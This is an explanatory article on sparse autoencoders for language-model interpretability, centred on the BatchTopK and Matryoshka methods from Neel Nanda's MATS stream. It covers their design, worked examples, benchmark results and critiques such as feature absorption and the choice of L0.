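# BatchTopK and Matryoshka sparse autoencoders from Neel Nanda's MATS stream

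## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why did Nanda's MATS stream try to train better ones?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what neural networks compute, train SAEs in the hope that each entry will match one concept a person can recognise. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) describes a version that lets the number of active entries vary from one token (a word or piece of a word) to the next. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with dictionaries nested inside one another, so that general concepts are kept alongside specific ones.

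Neel Nanda, an author of both papers, leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and mentors newcomers through MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars). MATS is a nonprofit that funds research fellowships of about twelve weeks, mostly in Berkeley and London, and had 631 alumni by August 2026, according to *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open*. MATS calls the group around a mentor a stream. About 60 scholars have taken part in Nanda's stream, according to MATS's page *Neel Nanda*. They usually work in pairs, meet Nanda every week and write an interpretability paper. Nanda publishes a list of suggested research directions with each round of applications. Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask joined in 2024, when the stream focused mainly on SAEs.

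### Why single neurons are hard to read

At any given point inside a language model, each token has a vector of numbers called an activation. Researchers mostly can't interpret an activation by taking one number, or neuron, at a time and asking what makes it fire. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A researcher learns very little from knowing that such a "polysemantic" neuron is active.

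The usual explanation is superposition. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. If a model gives each concept its own direction, and only a few concepts are present on any one token, the overlaps do little harm. The model can then have far more features (concepts it represents) than neurons, and each neuron helps represent many of them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks. Its evidence for real language models was indirect, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still gives the hypothesis in much the same form.

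### Encoder, decoder and loss

If features are directions, and few of them are active at once, then a researcher can try to recover them by looking for a large set of directions that rebuilds every activation from a handful of members. An SAE does this in two steps:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here x is the activation. The encoder turns it into f(x), a much longer list of numbers, with one for each latent (a learned entry in the dictionary). The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder has one direction per latent. It multiplies each direction by the latent's value and adds the results to produce x̂, an approximation of x. A latent may capture a feature well, badly or not at all, so the two terms are not interchangeable.

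Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many latents, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. The penalty is essential because, with more directions than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write any activation as a sum of directions, and nearly all of them are meaningless. Penalising the use of many latents narrows the choice.

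An SAE's dictionary size, or width, is its total number of latents, and its L0 is the average number active per token. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer with 512 neurons. Later SAEs on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, reached 98,304 latents with an L0 of about 44, so fewer than one latent in 2,000 is active on a typical token. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports that a human rater who did not know which was which scored early SAE latents as much more interpretable than neurons.

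### ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU

Researchers want to keep L0 low, but they cannot train on it directly because it is a count. A tiny change to a weight almost never changes a count, so gradient descent, which works by tiny changes, cannot lower it. Bricken and colleagues used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, as their σ, and penalized the L1 norm, the sum of all the latents' values, instead of L0.

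Because L1 penalises how strongly a latent fires as well as whether it fires, this substitute makes latents fire too weakly, a side effect called shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) illustrates this with an SAE that has one latent, whose correct value is 1. Training minimises (1 − f)² + λf, where f is the latent's activation, and the minimum is at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 1 the SAE outputs one half, so the reconstruction is worse, but the SAE is no sparser because the latent is still active. To fix this, the paper introduces the Gated SAE, which uses one part of the encoder to determine which latents fire and another to estimate how strongly, and applies the penalty only to the first part.

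Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. Its loss is reconstruction error plus an auxiliary term to revive "dead" latents, which have stopped firing on any input. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in their tests. Without the penalty, there is no shrinkage, and whoever trains the SAE sets L0 directly by choosing k. The drawback is that every token gets exactly k latents, however much information its activation holds.

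JumpReLU SAEs, from Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, give each latent its own threshold θ. They set values below θ to zero and leave values above it unchanged. Suppose the encoder produces about 0.2 for a latent when its concept is absent and about 1 when it is present. ReLU keeps the 0.2, so the latent is active when it shouldn't be. Lowering the bias by 0.2 fixes this but also reduces the correct value from about 1 to about 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 sets the 0.2 to zero without changing the correct value.

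The hard part is learning θ, because the loss on any single token is flat in θ except where it jumps. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, noticed that the average loss over many tokens is not flat. Raise a latent's threshold slightly, and the latent switches off on the few tokens where it had only just cleared the bar. Each of those tokens costs some reconstruction accuracy and saves λ in penalty. In symbols, for latent i,

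$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid \pi_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\,p_i(\theta_i)$$

where πᵢ is the encoder's output before thresholding, Iᵢ measures the accuracy lost, and pᵢ(θᵢ) is the density of tokens sitting right at the threshold. The team estimated this from the tokens that fall in a narrow window around θ. In practice that means a straight-through estimator: during the backward pass, the training code replaces the step function's useless slope with an invented one that is non-zero inside the window. The same trick makes it possible to penalise L0 itself, with no L1 stand-in.

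On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as faithfully as TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. But users set the penalty λ rather than L0, and have to train the SAE to find out what L0 a given λ produces. To get close to 16, 32 and 64 active latents, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda needed penalties of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, and of 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B. They also objected that the original JumpReLU paper, which Nanda co-wrote, had for this reason compared SAEs with quite different sparsity levels. With BatchTopK, they tried to keep TopK's direct control over L0 without giving every token the same number of active latents.

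### What goes wrong in large dictionaries

The sparsest description of an activation is often not the most readable one, though all these methods assume it is. Researchers have named three ways in which this assumption fails.

Feature splitting occurs when several specific latents replace one general latent as the dictionary grows. A small SAE may have a latent for punctuation marks, while a larger one has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, but none for punctuation in general. Each new latent is easy to interpret, and the finer set is better for some purposes. But losing the general latent matters if the language model itself uses the general concept.

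Feature absorption is harder to spot. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined a latent in a Gemma 2 2B SAE that fires on words starting with S, but not on "short". A separate latent for the word "short" fires instead, and its direction includes part of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but had almost no effect once the researchers removed that part, which confirmed the absorption. SAEs are trained to use few latents at a time, and absorption lets them represent "short" with one latent instead of two. In an artificial setting with four known features, the SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the hundreds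 of language-model SAEs they tested. Anyone hoping to use a latent as a detector, for example of deceptive behaviour, has to worry about exceptions of this kind that nobody has noticed.

Feature composition joins concepts that have no such hierarchy. With three colours and three shapes, an autoencoder can describe every coloured shape using six latents, two active at a time, or nine latents, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. A sparsity penalty therefore favours a latent for "red triangle" over separate latents for "red" and "triangle", even if the language model represents colour and shape separately.

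### Larger SAEs partly re-describe smaller ones

During their time in Nanda's stream, Bussmann and Leask studied how much of a larger dictionary is new and how much is the same content divided differently. They began with a 2024 post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, and followed it with a full paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025). For the paper, the team trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If a latent improved the reconstruction, it added information the smaller SAE lacked, and they called it a novel latent. If it made the reconstruction worse, it duplicated information the smaller SAE already had, and they called it a reconstruction latent. They couldn't test every combination, so they sorted latents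 by how closely their decoder directions matched any direction in the smaller SAE, which predicted the outcome fairly well.

In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 of them (about 43%) had no close match in an SAE with 768 latents. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure". (The later Matryoshka paper cites the same work for a figure of one-third.) The remaining latents mostly represent information the smaller SAE already captured, but fewer of them need to be active at a time. Adding only the unmatched latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%, while switching to the larger SAE cut it by 18%, so new information accounts for roughly half of the gain. Two SAEs of the same size shared 94% of their latents by the same measure, so chance differences between training runs do not explain the result.

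Some reconstruction latents closely resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, so they seemed to be combinations of those latents. To check, the team trained a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE was a BatchTopK SAE with 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each direction. It decomposed the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. When the team gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five options, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

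The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the decomposition leaves out a good deal of what distinguishes the Einstein latent. Still, the work is hard to reconcile with the hope that a big enough SAE would find a single correct list of a model's concepts. Leask and colleagues advised people to try several dictionary sizes and keep whichever suits the task. Training several SAEs takes a lot of compute, and keeping one forces a choice between general concepts and specific ones. Matryoshka SAEs were an attempt to get both from a single dictionary.

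### Nanda's list of February 2025

SAEs had been the main interest in earlier rounds, but by the time Nanda opened applications for summer 2025, both methods were public and Nanda had become less enthusiastic about SAEs. Nanda was still willing to supervise SAE projects, but thought the technique was unlikely to be a complete solution and planned for the stream to work on a wider range of topics, such as models that reason at length before answering.

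Within SAEs, Nanda favoured work that would measure or fix their basic problems. His list included absorption and the question of whether SAEs learn the right concepts at all. He suspected that researchers' explanations of latents were often much too general, and he was worried that the standard automatic scores for interpretability were high even for language models with random, untrained weights. He also listed the problem of latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, which are more common in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and tend to be hard to interpret. He even asked for better evidence that superposition is real.

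Nanda listed Matryoshka SAEs among the possible fixes and noted that Bussmann had co-invented them. He asked applicants to find out how big an improvement they were, and whether researchers should "just switch to using them all the time" or whether the new SAEs had flaws of their own.

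## How does BatchTopK work, and does it beat TopK and JumpReLU?

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latent values for each token. BatchTopK changes that step by pooling the values from all n tokens in a training batch and keeping the n × k largest. L0 still averages k, but individual tokens can use more or fewer latents. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda first shared the idea in a forum post in July 2024, during the sixth round of MATS. They had tried it in a single sweep of training runs on GPT-2 Small and warned that the improvement might be a fluke. Their December workshop paper added a second language model and a comparison with JumpReLU.

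### From a batch rule to a single threshold

At each training step, the encoder computes a value for every latent on every token in the batch. The experiments used batches of 4,096 tokens, so a dictionary of 12,288 latents produces about 50 million values. With k = 32, BatchTopK keeps the largest 131,072 of them and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then rebuilds all the activations from what is left. The loss is

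$$\mathcal{L}(X) = \|X - \hat{X}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$$

where X is the batch of activations and X̂ the reconstruction. The second term is TopK's auxiliary term for dead latents. Here e is the part of the activations that the SAE failed to rebuild, and ê is an attempt to rebuild that part using only dead latents, usually the 512 with the highest values. With α at 1/32, this term has little effect on the latents that already work, but it gives the dead ones a gradient to learn from.

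For example, take a batch of three tokens with k = 2. Assume the decoder directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and that the four latents listed for each token together rebuild its activation perfectly. Setting a latent to zero then adds the square of its value to the error.

| Token | Latent values | TopK keeps | Squared error | BatchTopK keeps | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
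| A | 9, 7, 6, 5 | 9, 7 | 61 | 9, 7, 6, 5 | 0 |
| B | 4, 1, 0.5, 0.2 | 4, 1 | 0.29 | 4 | 1.29 |
| C | 8, 3, 2, 1 | 8, 3 | 5 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | | six values | 66.29 | six values | 15.29 |

The errors on B and C grow, but the error on A falls by much more. Under these assumptions, no other choice of six values gives a lower total error. Real decoder directions overlap, so this guarantee doesn't hold exactly in practice. The selection rule also affects what the SAE learns. An SAE trained with one rule performed poorly when the team ran it with the other.

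The batch rule is awkward once training is over, because whether a latent fires on a token depends on the other tokens in the batch. In the example, C loses its value of 3 only because A has so many large ones. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{z_{i,j}(X) \mid z_{i,j}(X) > 0\}\big]$$

Here z is a latent's value after the batch selection, and θ is the smallest value that survives selection in a batch (4 in the example), averaged over a number of batches. Once θ is fixed, the SAE works like a JumpReLU SAE, except that all the latents share one threshold instead of each learning its own. On GPT-2 Small, the fixed threshold worked slightly better than the batch rule, probably because each batch's cut-off is a noisy estimate of θ.

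Later users have kept this two-stage arrangement, sometimes with changes. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs trained with the exact batch rule and run with a fixed threshold. *MetaSAEs* (2026) counts how often pairs of latents fire together. Under the batch rule, those counts would have depended on how the tokens were grouped, so the paper uses a separate threshold for each latent, set so that the latent fires about as often as it did under the batch rule.

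### Results on GPT-2 and Gemma

For the paper, the team trained SAEs of all three types on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE saw one billion tokens of web text, with k set to 16, 32 or 64. The dictionaries had between 3,072 and 24,576 latents for GPT-2 and 16,384 for Gemma. The team measured reconstruction error and downstream loss, which is how much worse the language model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation.

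BatchTopK beat TopK on both measures in all of the Gemma runs and most of the GPT-2 runs. The BatchTopK SAEs used different numbers of latents for different tokens, ranging in one SAE from one to more than 80. Many of the low counts came from the marker that opens each text, which carries almost no information but would still use k latents in a TopK SAE.

The comparison with JumpReLU is less clear. BatchTopK did better on both measures on GPT-2. On Gemma, it had lower reconstruction error at all three sparsity levels but lower downstream loss only at k = 16. Downstream loss is arguably more important, since an SAE can rebuild most of an activation and still lose the part that the language model uses. Bussmann and colleagues call the two methods' reconstruction performance "comparable" in the abstract for the NeurIPS workshop, but write in the paper's introduction that BatchTopK consistently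 does better.

JumpReLU may also have been at a disadvantage in these runs. The team trained every SAE on one billion tokens at the same learning rate, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues had trained their JumpReLU SAEs on eight billion tokens at less than a quarter of that rate. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post from a later MATS project, reports that the original JumpReLU recipe needed about two billion tokens and that L0 hardly responded to the penalty for the first billion. If that is typical, some of BatchTopK's lead over JumpReLU could come from stopping JumpReLU's training early.

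Evidence from other groups is mostly inconclusive. In *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 layer and found BatchTopK no better at reconstruction at any of four dictionary sizes. But their TopK error falls from 0.059 to 0.010 when the dictionary size doubles, then rises to 0.055 when it doubles again, which suggests that something other than the selection rule was driving the results.

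The BatchTopK team didn't measure whether the latents were interpretable, so the paper's case for BatchTopK is entirely about reconstruction. The team expected BatchTopK latents to be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the two designs are so similar. That is plausible, since human raters in Rajamanoharan and colleagues' study had found little difference in interpretability even between TopK and JumpReLU latents.

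Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, argue that because BatchTopK pools the whole batch, it can select a latent that fires rarely but very strongly over one that fires often at moderate strength and may be more informative. They call this an "activation lottery". Their alternative first narrows the batch to a pool of latents with high overall scores, then applies BatchTopK. On Pythia-160M, a small open model, BatchTopK still had the best reconstruction, but some versions of the alternative were better at picking out known concepts and showed less absorption. The SAEs were trained on only 25 million tokens, though. In a test on artificial data built to expose the lottery, BatchTopK trained well and the alternative did not, so the proposed explanation remains untested.

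### Is direct control over L0 an advantage?

Bussmann and colleagues' second reason to prefer BatchTopK was that its users can choose L0 in advance. The paper states that setting an explicit sparsity is not possible with JumpReLU's penalty. That is true of the standard penalty, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already published a replacement in July 2024:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}}(x) = \lambda\left(\frac{\|f(x)\|_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2$$

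Here ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of active latents. The penalty is zero when this number equals the target and grows as the number moves away from the target in either direction. The straight-through estimator that trains the thresholds also works for this penalty. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the resulting SAEs came close to their target sparsity and reconstructed activations about as well as those trained with the usual penalty.

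Nanda's team at Google DeepMind later used a quadratic penalty of this kind for *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a large public release of JumpReLU SAEs. The team describes JumpReLU as "a slight Pareto improvement over other approaches", meaning a slightly better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They also added a second penalty on latents that fire too often, and count the ability to do this as another advantage of JumpReLU.

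The quadratic penalty pushes a JumpReLU SAE toward a target L0 but doesn't guarantee that it gets there. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports training JumpReLU SAEs with this penalty and a target of 256 active latents, with noise deliberately added to the encoder's output. At the two highest noise levels, L0 fell to 122 and 203. TopK and BatchTopK stayed at their chosen L0 because the selection rule fixes it. Ordinary training has no such noise, so the practical difference is probably small. BatchTopK's more important advantage in 2024 and 2025 may have been that it was easier to train, which is the explanation the MATS post gives for its popularity.

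### The cost of a wrong k

Direct control over L0 is only useful if you know what L0 should be. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, roughly the number of features present on an average token, and that an SAE with a lower L0 learns the wrong latents. Before that, most researchers had treated L0 as a free choice between a sparser description at lower values and a more accurate reconstruction at higher ones.

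Their proof uses two perpendicular features, each of strength 1 when present, and an SAE that can use only one latent per token. The first feature appears alone on 40% of tokens, both appear on another 40%, and neither appears on the rest. A latent that matches the first feature has no error when that feature is alone but misses the second feature when both are present, so its average squared error is 0.4. A latent that points halfway between the two has a squared error of 0.5 when the first feature is alone and none when both are present, for an average of 0.2. Training therefore favours the halfway latent, even though it corresponds to neither feature.

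The same thing happened in a larger artificial setting with 50 features, an average of 11 of them present at a time. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, but the squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE given the correct features and held to the same L0. Setting L0 too high, at 18, also produced mixtures but left many latents intact. Lowering L0 from too high a value to 11 during training worked well, but an SAE that started with L0 too low never fully recovered.

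This is a problem for the BatchTopK paper, which ranks SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0. When L0 is too low, better reconstruction can mean a worse dictionary, and the paper's values of k may well have been too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and tested them with sparse probing, which uses only a few latents to detect a labelled concept. The SAEs did best with an L0 of around 200, more than three times the largest k that Bussmann and colleagues tried.

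The figure of 200 is less certain than the results on artificial data because nobody knows the true features of a real language model. It is based on probing scores and on how much the decoder directions overlap. Mixed latents tend to share components, so overlap should be lowest near the right L0. On one Gemma layer, however, overlap was almost flat across a wide range of L0 values, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. The right L0 should also be somewhat lower for the Gemma SAEs in the BatchTopK paper, because they have half as many latents as the 32,768-latent dictionaries used in this test.

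JumpReLU was less affected than BatchTopK by an L0 set too high. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the two performed similarly at low L0, but JumpReLU was much better at probing when L0 was high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is because JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent. In a BatchTopK SAE, some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200 and others seemed more mixed, as if the shared threshold was too strict for some and too lenient for others.

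These JumpReLU SAEs used a newer training recipe from Anthropic, with a smoother sparsity penalty and an extra term to revive dead latents. In the artificial setting, a wide range of penalties led to an L0 close to the correct 11. So the indirect control of L0 that Bussmann and colleagues saw as a drawback may sometimes help, because the penalty can lead the SAE towards a sensible L0, whereas BatchTopK users have to guess k.

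### BatchTopK in crosscoders

Some of the best evidence for BatchTopK's usefulness comes from crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on two language models at once. Each latent has one value but two decoder directions, one for each model. Researchers use crosscoders to study what fine-tuning changes. If a latent's decoder direction for the original model has shrunk to zero, they take the latent to represent a concept that exists only in the fine-tuned model.

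Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this inference often fails with an L1 penalty. Their MATS project, supervised by Nanda, compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. The L1 penalty increases with the length of both directions, so if a concept is less important in the original model, the penalty can push that model's direction to zero even though the concept is still there. The crosscoder can also use a "chat-only" latent for a concept in the chat model and other latents for the same concept in the original, since the penalty is the same either way.

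The team trained one crosscoder with L1 and another with BatchTopK, both with an L0 of about 100. The L1 version found 3,176 apparently chat-only latents, but when the team checked whether these helped explain the original model's activations, most turned out to be artifacts. The BatchTopK version found fewer, and most were genuine. They included latents for several kinds of refusal, for false statements by the user and for questions about the model's feelings.

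To test whether these latents affected behaviour, the team took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that looked most specific to the chat model and ranked them by how specific they looked. They added either the top or the bottom half to the original model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Over nine tokens near the start of a response, the top half reduced the gap to the chat model's normal predictions by 50%, and the bottom half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking was useless for predicting which latents had a larger effect.

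With all their latents in use, the BatchTopK and L1 crosscoders both closed 78% of the gap between the models on those early tokens and 59% over full responses. BatchTopK's individual latents separated what was new from what was shared more clearly than L1's did. Minder and colleagues attribute this to the absence of a penalty on direction length and to competition between latents for a limited number of places. TopK and JumpReLU also avoid L1, and an ordinary TopK crosscoder would have both of these properties. The experiment is therefore a good argument for dropping L1, but it provides little evidence about whether selecting across a batch is better than selecting for each token.

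## How do Matryoshka SAEs work, and what do they fix or break?

A Matryoshka SAE is one dictionary that has to work at several sizes. It must reconstruct each activation using only its first group of latents, using only its first two groups, and so on up to the full dictionary. The name, which refers to Russian nesting dolls, comes from Matryoshka Representation Learning, a 2022 method for training vectors that remain useful when truncated to their first few entries.

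Two groups independently applied the idea to SAEs and chose the same name. Noa Nabeshima published *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* in December 2024, with experiments on a small language model trained on children's stories. A week later, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda published *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*. Their work came out of Bussmann and Leask's MATS extension and used Gemma 2 2B. Nabeshima and Bussmann then wrote the 2025 paper with Adam Karvonen and Nanda for ICML, a machine learning conference. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, also report arriving at the method independently.

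### One dictionary, several reconstruction errors

The loss is a sum of reconstruction errors, one for each size:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \big\|x - \big(W_{dec}^{1:m}\,f(x)_{1:m} + b_{dec}\big)\big\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

Here 𝓜 is the list of sizes, and the subscript 1:m means the decoder uses only the first m latents. The last term is the usual one for reviving dead latents.

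The encoder runs once per token. BatchTopK then picks the active latents from the whole dictionary, so there is one overall L0 target and no separate limit for the smaller nested dictionaries. The training code starts from the decoder's bias and adds the contribution of each group of latents in turn, recording the reconstruction error after each addition. With five groups, a latent in the first group affects all five errors, while a latent in the last group affects only one. This favours early latents that are useful on many tokens. In the forum post's SAE, the first 2,304 of 36,864 latents accounted for about two-thirds of the active latents on an average token.

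After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule. Each latent then fires independently of the others, so users can discard the outer groups and run a smaller SAE.

Nabeshima's original version drew ten sizes at random for each batch, always including the full dictionary, and used a sparsity penalty instead of BatchTopK. For Gemma, Bussmann and colleagues chose five fixed sizes, which scored slightly better.

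### Why nesting discourages absorption

An example with invented frequencies shows the effect. Let p ("punctuation") and c ("comma") be perpendicular directions of length 1. The activation is p alone on 30% of tokens, p + c on 10%, and zero on the rest.

A faithful SAE has one latent for p and one for c, so its L0 is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. In an SAE with absorption, the p latent does not fire on commas, and a second latent pointing along p + c fires instead. This SAE also reconstructs every activation perfectly, but its L0 is only 0.4, so ordinary SAE training favors it. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) states the same result for any two perpendicular features where one occurs only with the other.

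Now suppose the first latent also has to reconstruct the input alone. The faithful latent misses c on 10% of tokens, for an average squared error of 0.1. The absorbing latent misses both p and c on those tokens. The squared length of p + c is 2, so the average squared error is 0.2.

| Arrangement | L0 | Error with both latents | Error with the first latent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
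| Absorbed | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| First latent tilted 17° from p towards c | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.07 |

Absorption still saves 0.1 active latents per token, but it now adds 0.1 to the error. With an explicit penalty of λ per active latent, absorption lowers the total loss only if λ is above 1. A plain SAE with a penalty that high would get a lower loss by never firing its p latent.

The last row of the table shows a different problem. If the first latent points at an angle θ from p towards c, and its value is the activation's projection onto that direction, the error from using that latent alone is 0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ). This is lowest at about 17 degrees, where it is 0.07. The tilted latent is slightly worse on full stops but much better on commas, so its overall error is lower than that of a latent pointing exactly along p. This is feature hedging, in which a latent mixes in part of a related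 feature because the SAE has too few latents to represent both.

The example also assumes that the first latent learns punctuation. *HiPACE* (2026), a theoretical analysis of absorption, finds that the nested loss guarantees this only under extra assumptions, for example about symmetry in the data. A commenter on Nabeshima's post gave a case where this might fail. In that case, the general feature occurs on 30% of tokens with strength 2, so leaving it out adds 1.2 to the error, while the specific feature occurs on 15% with strength 10, so leaving it out adds 15. The SAE would probably learn the specific feature first and fold the general one into it.

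Nesting also does not separate latents in the same group, because they are always available together. Nabeshima raised a version of this problem for neighbouring latents, which a randomly chosen cut-off seldom separates. With the five fixed sizes used for Gemma, the last group alone holds 34,816 latents, and the nested loss does not penalise absorption among them.

### Artificial data and children's stories

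The first test used 20 features arranged in a tree, where each feature could occur only if its parent did. In a standard SAE, the parent latents turned off whenever their children were active. In the Matryoshka SAE they stayed on, and the decoder directions nearly matched the true features. Nabeshima noted that this worked on most runs, but that one or two latents sometimes got stuck in a bad state.

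On the children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the equivalent latent often didn't fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which now had their own latents. With 25,000 latents, the closest match in a standard SAE fired only on variants of "she", while a Matryoshka SAE had a latent whose activations correlated at 0.98 with those of the original female-words latent. Nabeshima still found what looked like absorption in the Matryoshka SAE, but less often.

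### The test on Gemma 2 2B

For the main experiment, Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens. The nested dictionaries had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. They compared these SAEs with ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and P-Annealing SAEs, the last of which change their sparsity penalty during training. They trained every SAE on the same data in the same order. Since the Matryoshka SAEs also used BatchTopK, the comparison with plain BatchTopK isolates the effect of nesting.

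The scores come from *SAEBench* (2025), a public set of tests that Karvonen co-led and Nanda helped to supervise. Its developers built it because reconstruction and sparsity alone are weak evidence of whether an SAE is useful. The table gives the results at an L0 of 40.

| Measure | What it tests | Matryoshka result |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | How much of the activation the SAE rebuilds | 70%, against 72% for BatchTopK |
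| Downstream loss | How well the language model predicts text from the rebuilt activations | Close to the other types, especially at higher L0 |
| Absorption rate | How often the latent for a first letter fails because another latent has taken over | 0.05, against 0.49 for BatchTopK |
| Feature splitting | How many latents it takes to represent one first letter | One, against three for BatchTopK |
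| Sparse probing | How well the most relevant latent sorts texts by, for example, profession or sentiment | Best at low L0, and ahead of BatchTopK at every L0 |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether switching off a few latents removes a bias, such as "nurses are women", from a classifier | Clearly best |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether switching off one concept's latents harms only that concept's classifier | Clearly best |
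| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can predict, from a description of a latent, where it fires | About equal to BatchTopK |

Absorption shows the largest difference. To measure it, SAEBench trains a classifier, or probe, to predict a word's first letter from the activation. It then looks for words where the probe is right, the SAE's main latents for that letter fail to fire fully, and some other latent supplies the missing direction. The forum post's experiment, on layer 8 with a smaller dictionary, found rates of about 0.03 and 0.29. The gap was roughly tenfold in both experiments, so it doesn't depend on one layer or dictionary size.

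The absorption result may depend more on the task. Nesting should help most with first letters, because they are very general features that a Matryoshka SAE can learn in its early groups, while the words that absorb them are very specific. The score is weak evidence about absorption between two fairly specific features in the same outer group. Testing at an L0 of 40 also makes Matryoshka SAEs look somewhat better by comparison, because absorption in ordinary SAEs gets worse as they become sparser, and 40 is well below the L0 at which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's BatchTopK SAEs did best. In the final version of the paper, Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on first-letter tasks for absorption and on a single language model for most of their tests.

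The concept-removal results are better evidence that the latents are useful, because they involve other concepts and test what happens when researchers intervene. Matryoshka latents also share fewer components with each other, so there is less feature composition. In the largest dictionary, a meta-SAE explained only 42% of the variance in their decoder directions, compared with 55% for BatchTopK.

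The team also trained Matryoshka SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. On almost every measure, these SAEs improved or held steady as they grew, while the other types often got worse. This may matter more in practice than any single score, because a large dictionary is meant to add specific concepts without losing general ones.

The small loss in reconstruction is expected if absorption is partly a way to get more accuracy from a fixed number of active latents. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that downstream loss remains comparable because the latents better match what the language model uses. This is plausible, but the tests don't establish it. On models trained to play chess and Othello, where researchers know many of the features an SAE should find, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than the other types, and somewhat worse at high L0. The team attributes the decline to the small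 size of the chess model. Board features may also be less hierarchical than words, which would leave less absorption to prevent.

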